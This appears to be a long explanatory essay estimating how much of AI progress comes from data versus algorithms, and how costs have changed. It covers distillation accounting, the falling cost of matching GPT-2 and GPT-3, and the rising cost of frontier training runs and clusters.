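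Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns which other continuations were plausible as well as which token came next, which is all that ordinary pretraining shows it. Some writers use the word more loosely for any training on text from a stronger model.

### Millidge's argument

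In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress forecasters call algorithmic comes from data, and that they should count data separately from compute and algorithms. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its design and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on.

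Qwen3's larger dataset also took more compute to train on, so part of its advantage comes from scale rather than better data. A model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's would be a cleaner test of data quality. Millidge expects such a model would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but nobody has released one.

Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. This spending shows that developers value better data, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge admits that the essay is based on experience and gives no detailed evidence.

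Ho finds the argument plausible, especially for synthetic data and distillation, which can cut training compute dramatically. But he is not convinced that the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to exclude models using these methods still found extremely fast progress.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that data contributed more than learning algorithms to a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2.

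Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains came from.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) and Han ran a similar test in September 2026 and published it on the website of Patel's interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, which includes the model's design, the method for updating its parameters and settings such as the learning rate.

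The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a crawl of the whole web, filtered with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. They also measured how performance grew across five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. At every budget they looked for the best split of compute between model size and data. All the models used the same tokens and passages of the same length. They scored each model by its average on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

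| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The individual gains are for 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 15-fold joint gain comes from compounding a yearly factor of 1.57 over six years. The recipe gain of 24 percent a year is close to Byrnes's guess of 30 percent.

Patel and Han concluded that improvements to the recipe and to the data are mostly independent. In the grid of 49 combinations, adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But if the compute gains were independent, they should multiply to a factor of about 44, three times the joint gain they measured. Both results can be right if a one-point difference in benchmark score does not always correspond to the same factor of compute. With very little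 compute, for instance, even the best combination may score hardly better than guessing.

Because the gains overlap, data's share of the improvement depends on which change comes first. Suppose both individual gains are measured from the 2019 combination. If the new data comes first, it brings a 12-fold gain and the new recipe adds only 1.25-fold, so data accounts for 92 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe comes first, data still adds about fourfold and accounts for 52 percent. Data's share is at least half either way, but this result applies only to these recipes and datasets at this small scale.

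A different choice of datasets could change the result. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, DCLM, a dataset from 2024, scored higher than UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han also say their error ranges understate the uncertainty about recipes, because results depend heavily on settings they could tune only to a limited extent.

### Why they measured benchmarks instead of loss

Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on pages that repeat one sentence would soon have a loss near zero on similar pages, but would be useless for anything else. Testing every model on the same text only partly solves this, since it favours whichever dataset most resembles that text.

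Benchmarks measure something closer to what users want, but they have a similar bias. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, which probably do little to prepare a small model for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Benchmark scores are also noisy. The NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though it was better at predicting web text.

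In the BETR experiments, the benefit of filtering depended heavily on the benchmark. Filtering cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. When the researchers selected text to resemble their ten main benchmarks, the model trained on it did best on those ten. On 39 other benchmarks it came third, with 44.2 points, behind a model trained on data selected for those 39 (46.4) and one that used an earlier general filter (46.3).

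Developers of public datasets usually test their filters on benchmarks much like the ones Patel and Han used. The 12-fold gain therefore probably overstates how much models improved overall because of better data. Millidge accepts a version of this point and expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Hardly anyone tests models for that kind of knowledge, and Millidge thinks this is right.

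### Whether larger models gain as much

Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run would have to repeat it many times.

The BETR study supports this. The best policy was to keep the top 3 percent of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the top 30 percent at 10²³. The researchers fitted a formula to the trend:

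percentage of text to keep ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. With GPT-3's compute, this comes to about 30 percent. It reaches 100 percent at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is far beyond the experiments, and the researchers warn that another formula may fit better as the share approaches 100 percent. The trend was also much weaker when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found a similar pattern in models that learn from pictures and captions, where the best data lost its value with repetition.

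Even so, data quality matters in much larger runs than Patel and Han's. *Physics of Language Models* cites tests in which NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Training each model takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, 4,800 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The average score on ten benchmarks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, although all three datasets were already filtered.

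Better data may sometimes only speed up learning. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) argues that selecting data raises the best level a model can reach only if the original text differs from what the model has to do. Otherwise, a model trained on the original text reaches the same level, and the advantage of selection tends to shrink as training continues. Web pages are quite unlike the exam questions in benchmarks, so some of the benchmark gains could well persist in larger runs.

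Dataset size could also make data more important at large scale. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP should train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText is large enough for that. But GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to repeat OpenWebText 33 times if it had used no other text. Patel and Han's experiment could not detect the advantage of more text.

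### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, parameter updates can become unstable, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Mixture-of-experts designs, better placement of normalisation steps and more efficient software all help with these problems. Even in these small experiments, their version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile.

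An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of this benefit, because older recipes still work at that size. The benefit is also hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain, because that gain has no finite value at performance levels the old recipe cannot reach.

Other improvements are counted as extra compute. FlashAttention, which calculates attention with less movement of data, tripled the speed of some training setups, according to Byrnes. This speedup is counted as higher utilisation, so if a developer uses the time saved to train a larger model, the gain appears to come from scale alone.

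These benefits count against the claim that scale rather than algorithms drove progress, because developers would have wasted much of the extra compute without the newer methods. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is therefore not evidence that algorithms mattered little at the frontier.

### Does distillation only pass on compute?

Ho's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took only 3 percent as much compute to train, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher. Training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute, so the first student saved no compute. If BERT had taught ten such students, each student's training plus a tenth of BERT's would have come to 13 percent of BERT's compute.

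Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation saves compute overall. Using the approximation of 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass, the full cost is roughly

6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The total compute for distillation includes training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher. If the student has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, and the teacher has 10 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens, the student's own training takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is 1.46 × 10²² FLOP, about 24 times as much.

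Busbridge and colleagues tested students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. For a single student, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation when they counted the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation was worthwhile only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute for the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training did as well even when they left out the teacher's compute.

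Distillation largely passes on the benefit of compute used earlier on the teacher model. Studies usually count only the compute used to train the student model, so they attribute to software a gain that partly came from scale.

With rephrased data, however, a larger generator model adds little. Niklaus and colleagues trained student models with 6.2 billion parameters on maths problems from generators of several sizes. The average score was 16.85 with a generator of 1 billion parameters and 16.69 with one of 27 billion. Kang and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from generators with more than about 8 billion parameters. If the students were mainly absorbing the generator's knowledge, the larger generators should have helped more. This does not rule out some transfer of knowledge, because even the small generators had probably been trained on far more text than the 21 billion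 tokens used for each student.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, tested another explanation, that synthetic text helps by packing more information into each token. Simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model had written. With DatologyAI's own rephrased data, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on ordinary web text. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting large gains, but the result with summaries fits the other two studies.

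Writing the new text also takes compute, which the usual figures don't include. Niklaus and colleagues used a generator with 1.7 billion parameters to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. By the 2N and 6N rules, this took only 0.3 percent of the arithmetic needed to train a model of GPT-3's size on the same number of tokens. It took about 8 percent of the chip time needed for that training in 8-bit on H100s, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. The earlier REWIRE project used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 H100-hours, over three times as many as repeating GPT-3's training run would take.

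Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to distil from. Ho notes that distillation can make an existing level of capability cheaper but does not let a developer get more from the largest training budget. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality has become cheaper. Small models distilled from the largest ones improve as the largest ones do, so some of the savings on older capabilities depend on developers continuing to pay for larger models.

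## Matching an older model for less

Repeating GPT-3's training run cost 12 to 17 times less in 2026 than in 2020. A developer who only wants a model as good as GPT-3 can save much more, because better algorithms and data also lower the cost. How much more depends on what "as good as GPT-3" means.

### Loss, benchmarks and usefulness

The strictest test of whether a new model matches an older one is loss, which measures how well each predicts the same text. Another is the score on a benchmark such as MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 answers about 44 percent of them correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A third test is practical usefulness, such as whether people who see answers from both models prefer the new one at least half the time.

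A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. It scores between 80 and 85 percent on MMLU, depending on how long it reasons before answering. But *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review of this model and a larger version, finds that both have very little knowledge of the world and notes many reports of poor results outside the kinds of reasoning OpenAI designed them for. So gpt-oss-20b is far better than GPT-3 at answering exam questions, but it may not be at recalling obscure facts.

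### GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 is the best-documented case, because Andrej Karpathy has published a complete recipe for matching it. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy puts the cost of training the original at about $43,000, based on 32 Google TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The training time comes from a Reddit thread and a model description, not from OpenAI's paper.

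On 29 January 2026, Karpathy's own program, nanochat, reached a slightly higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost $73 at $24 an hour for the server, about 600 times less. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 every year, in a note reproduced by Willison (2026).

The cost has kept falling. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that the first version needed about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2. The later times come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, except the last, which comes from RepoPilot, a service that summarises software projects.

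| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 12 | $290 | First version |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | Better design and settings |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Larger batches |
| Early March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More changes from the agent |

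At $40, the cost has fallen about 1,100-fold since 2019. The agent that found the March improvements autonomously ran experiments on a smaller model, and its changes, about 20 in all, made the larger model train 11 percent faster, according to Fortune (2026).

The biggest single step since January came when Karpathy switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, after trying three others without success. He repeated the ClimbMix run seven times, and the models scored just above GPT-2 on average, but three scored below it. The new dataset also changed the text used to measure loss, so nanochat's loss before the switch isn't comparable with its loss after.

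### Where the 600-fold fall came from

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough breakdown of the fall to $73:

6 (hardware prices) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes presents this as a guess that fits the total, not a measurement. Some of the factors can be checked against other figures.

Hourly prices support Byrnes's hardware factor, which assumes that computation per dollar improved 30 percent a year for seven years, or about 6.3 times in total. A TPU v3 device had a peak of 420 trillion FLOP/s and cost $8 an hour, while an H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and cost Karpathy $3 an hour. The H100 therefore offered 6.3 times as much peak computation per dollar.

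Software optimisation should raise utilisation. Karpathy's run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 50 percent of the chips' peak. GPT-2's utilisation depends on how much compute OpenAI used, which it never published. Karpathy believes GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI's estimate is about twice as high.

| | With 100 billion tokens | With Epoch AI's estimate |
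|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-2's utilisation | 11% | 23% |
| Gain from cheaper hardware | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Gain from higher utilisation | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Gain from using fewer FLOP | 21 | 44 |
| All factors multiplied | 590 | 590 |

Byrnes's estimates of a 2.5-fold gain from optimisation and a 40-fold gain from algorithms and data together are close to those in the second column. An earlier version of the essay suggested that optimisation could bring a gain of up to 20-fold. Byrnes revised it after readers objected that utilisation in large published runs had stayed between about 30 and 55 percent since 2019. A 2.5-fold gain is still plausible for GPT-2, whose utilisation seems to have been unusually low.

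The evidence for the division between algorithms and data is much weaker. In Patel and Han's small experiments, newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain, close to Byrnes's figures of 5 and 8. But combining them gave a gain of only about 15-fold, less than either column requires.

OpenAI's poor use of its data may explain the difference. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up to the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over. Karpathy could match GPT-2's accuracy on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens, most of them used only once. OpenAI could have made much of this saving in 2019 by collecting more text of the same quality. The follow-up estimates that improving the quality of the text without changing the amount gives only a two- to fourfold gain.

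### The same loss in 77 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, removes the effects of hardware and data. Contestants all use the same text and eight H100 GPUs to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (86 seconds), according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An automated research system later reached 77.5 seconds, according to AI Engineer (2026).

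Nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer FLOP. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a 1.1-fold gain to faster software, because the starting program was already well optimised.

The yearly rate depends on the starting date. Over the 22 months of the contest, a 31-fold gain is about 6.5-fold a year. But the first program trained a model much like the original GPT-2, so contestants began by adopting improvements that researchers had been making since 2019. Spread over the seven years from 2019, the same gain is only 1.6-fold a year.

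The gain also seems specific to small models. If a 31-fold improvement in algorithms had carried over to nanochat, it would account for almost all of nanochat's advantage over GPT-2, or more than all of it if GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, leaving little or no room for a contribution from better data. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun but found that several of its tricks did not help.

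### GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute

For GPT-3, one saving requires no new design at all. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would match its loss with a third of the compute, because OpenAI made GPT-3 too large for the amount of text it used. For GPT-3 itself, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 (limited size) + 0.25 (limited data) = 2.00

The shortage of data raised the loss four times as much as the limited size did. The smaller model has a more even balance:

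1.69 + 0.14 (limited size) + 0.17 (limited data) = 2.00

The exact ratio of parameters to training text is not critical. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on about half as much text, has a loss only 0.005 higher for nearly the same compute.

At the October 2026 rent for H100s, a threefold saving would cut the cost of matching GPT-3's loss from about $310,000 to $100,000, if the smaller model used the chips equally well. The smaller model would also cost about a twelfth as much to run, since it has a twelfth as many parameters. But the developer would need four times as much text, and this calculation assumes that text is as good as the text OpenAI used.

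### The 414-fold estimate

A much larger estimate, from early 2024, is meant to combine every improvement OpenAI could have used by then. It defines a GPT-3-level model as one that scores about the same as GPT-3 on a broad set of benchmarks and that users prefer to GPT-3 about half the time. By this estimate, OpenAI could have trained such a model with 170 times less compute. With better utilisation as well, it would have needed 414 times less hardware time, adjusted for chip speed. A cluster as powerful as GPT-3's 10,000 V100s would have finished in under an hour instead of 14.8 days.

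The writer gave each improvement a range of possible gains, drew a value from every range at random and multiplied them, repeating this many times. The middle values were:

| Improvement | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer transformer components | 2.5 | A sixfold gain in smaller models, reduced for scale |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5 | Published gains of four- to sevenfold, also reduced |
| OpenAI's unpublished methods | 3.5 | A guess based on its apparent lead over Google |
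| Chinchilla's proportions | 3.0 | Hoffmann's formula |
| Better data | 2.2 | Two projects that filtered web pages strictly |
| Higher utilisation | 2.5 | Later runs at 40 percent and above, against GPT-3's 20 |

These values multiply to about 360, not 414, because multiplying the middle values of uncertain quantities does not give exactly the middle value of their product. The writer excluded any method that needed a model at least as good as GPT-3, such as distillation from GPT-4.

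The largest gain, from OpenAI's unpublished methods, has the least evidence. The writer's 80 percent range for it is 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and the estimate depends on how one explains why Google's Gemini Ultra did not clearly beat GPT-4 despite using several times as much compute. Without this gain, the compute saving falls from 170-fold to about 50-fold.

Multiplying the rest is also risky, because the gains can overlap. The writer tried to allow for this by choosing each range as if the earlier improvements were already in place. Even so, the factor of 2.5 for newer transformer components is near the top of the 1.3- to 2.7-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues later measured.

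One reader objected that much of what people call algorithmic progress was not progress in algorithms. The reader argued that researchers before Chinchilla did not even try to find the cheapest combination of model size and data for a given loss, so later gains came partly from correcting that. Once developers do this properly, the reader saw about a sixfold gain since GPT-3, apart from mixture of experts, and little left to find. The reader expected more from data, since tiny models trained on suitable games can play chess or Go as well as strong human players.

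The writer replied that measuring algorithms this way would miss gains from data. That is fair if the goal is to match GPT-3 by any means. The objection is stronger against using the 170-fold figure to predict future progress in algorithms, because developers can correct the proportions only once.

The estimate also implies that a model matching GPT-3 could be trained with 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 170 times less compute than GPT-3 used and almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2. At October 2026 rents, that would cost about $1,800 if the H100s ran as efficiently as they do on the full GPT-3 run. Nobody had trained such a model when the writer made the estimate. The writer put a 27 percent chance on the saving in hardware time being more than 1,000-fold.

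### A better model for the same compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a more direct comparison, because it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3's compute could train a model with 3.6 billion active parameters on about 14.5 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 saw.

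In its newsletter, Epoch AI uses the model's much higher MMLU score to estimate that software improved two- to fivefold a year. Since the compute is the same, Epoch AI estimates how much more compute an older kind of model would have needed to reach that score, based on the scores of OpenAI's earlier models that did not reason before answering.

A simpler calculation shows that the range is wide because the annual rate depends on when the gain is assumed to have started. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent on MMLU, close to gpt-oss-20b's score, but used roughly 64 times as much compute to train. Spread over the five years since GPT-3, that 64-fold gain is about 2.2-fold a year. But GPT-4 already used better methods than GPT-3. If the whole gain came after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the rate was more than fivefold a year.

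Independent tests suggest that gpt-oss-20b was good but not exceptional for its time. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) compared OpenAI's two open models with six others on ten benchmarks and placed both in the middle of the group. The 20-billion-parameter version beat the 120-billion-parameter one on MMLU, so this score is a poor guide to which is more capable overall.

### Comparing the yearly rates

Karpathy's 2.5-fold a year includes cheaper chips, while the 414-fold estimate does not. The table separates them.

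| Case | What fell | Test | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 to January 2026 | Cost | CORE | 600 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2, same period | Hardware time, adjusted for chip speed and price | CORE | 94 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2, same period | Compute | CORE | 21–44 | 1.5–1.7 |
| GPT-3, 2020 to early 2024 | Hardware time, adjusted for chip speed | Benchmarks and preference | 414 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3, same period | Compute | Benchmarks and preference | 170 | 3.6 |
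| gpt-oss-20b, 2020 to 2025 | Compute | MMLU | about 40–5,000 | 2–5 |

The GPT-2 rate for compute is less than half the estimated rate for GPT-3. Some of that difference is probably real, because Chinchilla's proportions and mixture of experts help more in large runs, and nanochat does not use mixture of experts. The GPT-2 result is also better supported, because Karpathy trained the model and others can repeat the run, whereas the GPT-3 estimate combines gains that nobody had tested together.

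Studies of how quickly developers catch up with recent models give even faster rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) groups models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then estimates how fast the least compute needed for each score fell. The median is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The individual rates range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, mostly because each is based on only a few models. One critic called such a spread a sign that the method was unreliable. The analyst's own overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

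The critic agreed that catching up was faster than threefold a year, but gave reasons to think the benchmark figures overstated the rate. These reasons also apply to gpt-oss-20b.

### Why a benchmark match can flatter the newer model

Developers can select training text that resembles benchmark questions, as BETR does, or generate more of it. Some benchmark questions also end up on web pages that later models train on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before MMLU existed, so its MMLU score did not benefit from this kind of practice. A fairer test would first train the old and new models on the same practice material.

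Another problem is that gpt-oss-20b, as a reasoning model, spends extra compute on each answer, so part of its advantage comes from compute that the training total leaves out. If a user asks enough questions, the model that was cheaper to train may cost more overall.

Old benchmarks can also hide progress. In a comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch AI notes that later models score close to 100 percent on most tests where GPT-3 did better than guessing. These tests cannot show how much better the newer models are. The harder tests that can separate newer models are often too hard for GPT-3, so its score does not show how much more compute an old model would need to catch up.

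Anson Ho thinks that tuning for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. That seems reasonable for broad claims about software, but it is less reassuring about any single score, as gpt-oss-20b's weak knowledge of the world shows.

### What a follower does not pay for

The $73 for nanochat covers one successful run. It leaves out Karpathy's failed experiments, the work of the 36 people who contributed records to the speedrun, and the preparation of the dataset. The $43,000 for GPT-2 also leaves out OpenAI's experiments, but OpenAI had no recipe to copy. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, often know how it was reached, and can sometimes train on a stronger model's output.

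This difference led to a public dispute over DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek therefore got ten times GPT-3's compute for about what GPT-3's run would have cost to rent in 2020.

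That price is plausible for a single run, and DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the billions of dollars American companies were spending on AI as a whole. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei replied that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 NVIDIA chips, worth about $1 billion.

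Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, so he had an interest in making DeepSeek's achievement look less surprising, but his main point is right. The figures of $5.6 million for the training run and $1 billion for the company's chips can both be accurate, because the company can also use the chips for experiments, other models and serving users. OpenAI's spending shows a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the pretraining of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

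Some of the ideas that followers use took little compute to find. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The compute needed for the most demanding innovations doubled each year, but researchers could have developed about half of the 36 even if limited to the total compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

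## Why the largest training runs cost more each year

The most expensive training runs now cost far more than GPT-3's did because developers have increased the size of their largest runs much faster than the price of computation has fallen, though repeating GPT-3's run or matching its performance has become much cheaper.

### How fast spending has to grow

The cost of a run is its training compute divided by price-performance, so

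growth in run cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's price data, a dollar bought 49 percent more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.4-fold each year (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has compute growing four- to fivefold a year and chips improving by about 30 percent, which implies that costs rise 3.1- to 3.8-fold a year.

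Suppose the largest run costs $100 million in the first year and the 3.4-fold rate continues:

| Year | Compute of the largest run | Cost of the largest run | Cost of repeating the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 5 | $340 million | $67 million |
| 3 | 25 | $1.1 billion | $45 million |
| 4 | 125 | $3.8 billion | $30 million |

Better algorithms and data would make it even cheaper to match the first model. They would not necessarily lower the cost of the largest run, because a company competing to have the best model can spend the savings on improving its next model.

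GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern. By Epoch AI's estimate, Astra took about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. At the October 2026 rent for H100s, and with the utilisation NVIDIA achieved on a model of GPT-3's size, that much computation would cost

3,000 × $310,000 ≈ $930 million

Renting the chips for GPT-3's training run would have cost about $5.3 million in 2020, so the cost rose about 175-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. A company that owned its H100s would have paid about half as much for Astra. Both amounts are rough, because the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining, which would raise the cost.

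### The trend since 2016

Cottier and colleagues provide the best historical baseline, based on 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They calculated the ownership cost of each final run as they did for GPT-3, including electricity. This cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

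Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. This made the runs about twice as expensive on average, but costs still grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost of any one model. Its main weakness is that they had to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, which the company had never sold. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year.

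The table breaks down the average cost of a final training run, then the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The development costs include experiments and staff pay.

| | Final run | Whole development |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | about 23–29% |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research and engineering staff | not counted | 29–49% |

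Staff made up a similar share of development costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4, although OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4. Hardware spending across each model's whole development also grew, from $4 million to $90 million. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google gets its own TPUs cheaply. These figures exclude the cost of the data centre building and of acquiring training data.

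GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million by this method, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Starting from the cost of that run, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented estimate for a later model covers Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Two methods gave the same cost, one based on renting the chips at around $2 an hour each and the other on their loss of value plus electricity. The number of chip-hours is less certain, because it relies on xAI's vague public statements.

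Training Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much as training GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, a 2.9-fold increase per year. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, nearly 250 times as much as GPT-3's.

Growth may have slowed after that. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, the record cost as of July 2026 was roughly ten times GPT-4's, adjusted for inflation. That is close to the figure for Grok 4, so no later model with a cost estimate seems to have clearly passed it by then. But many leading models have no estimate, and the July figure predates Astra, which came out two months later.

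Cottier and colleagues' projection was almost exactly right if OpenAI paid market rents to train Astra, but somewhat high if the run cost around $490 million on owned H100s. It is unclear from the evidence which is the case, but either way the largest runs now cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What the clusters cost

The hardware costs far more than any single run. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) for a site in Memphis, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. An H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100.

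| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | $58.0 billion |

The site cost $35.8 billion, about 150 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's cluster. But Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI, all use it, so this figure is not the price of a cluster for one run.

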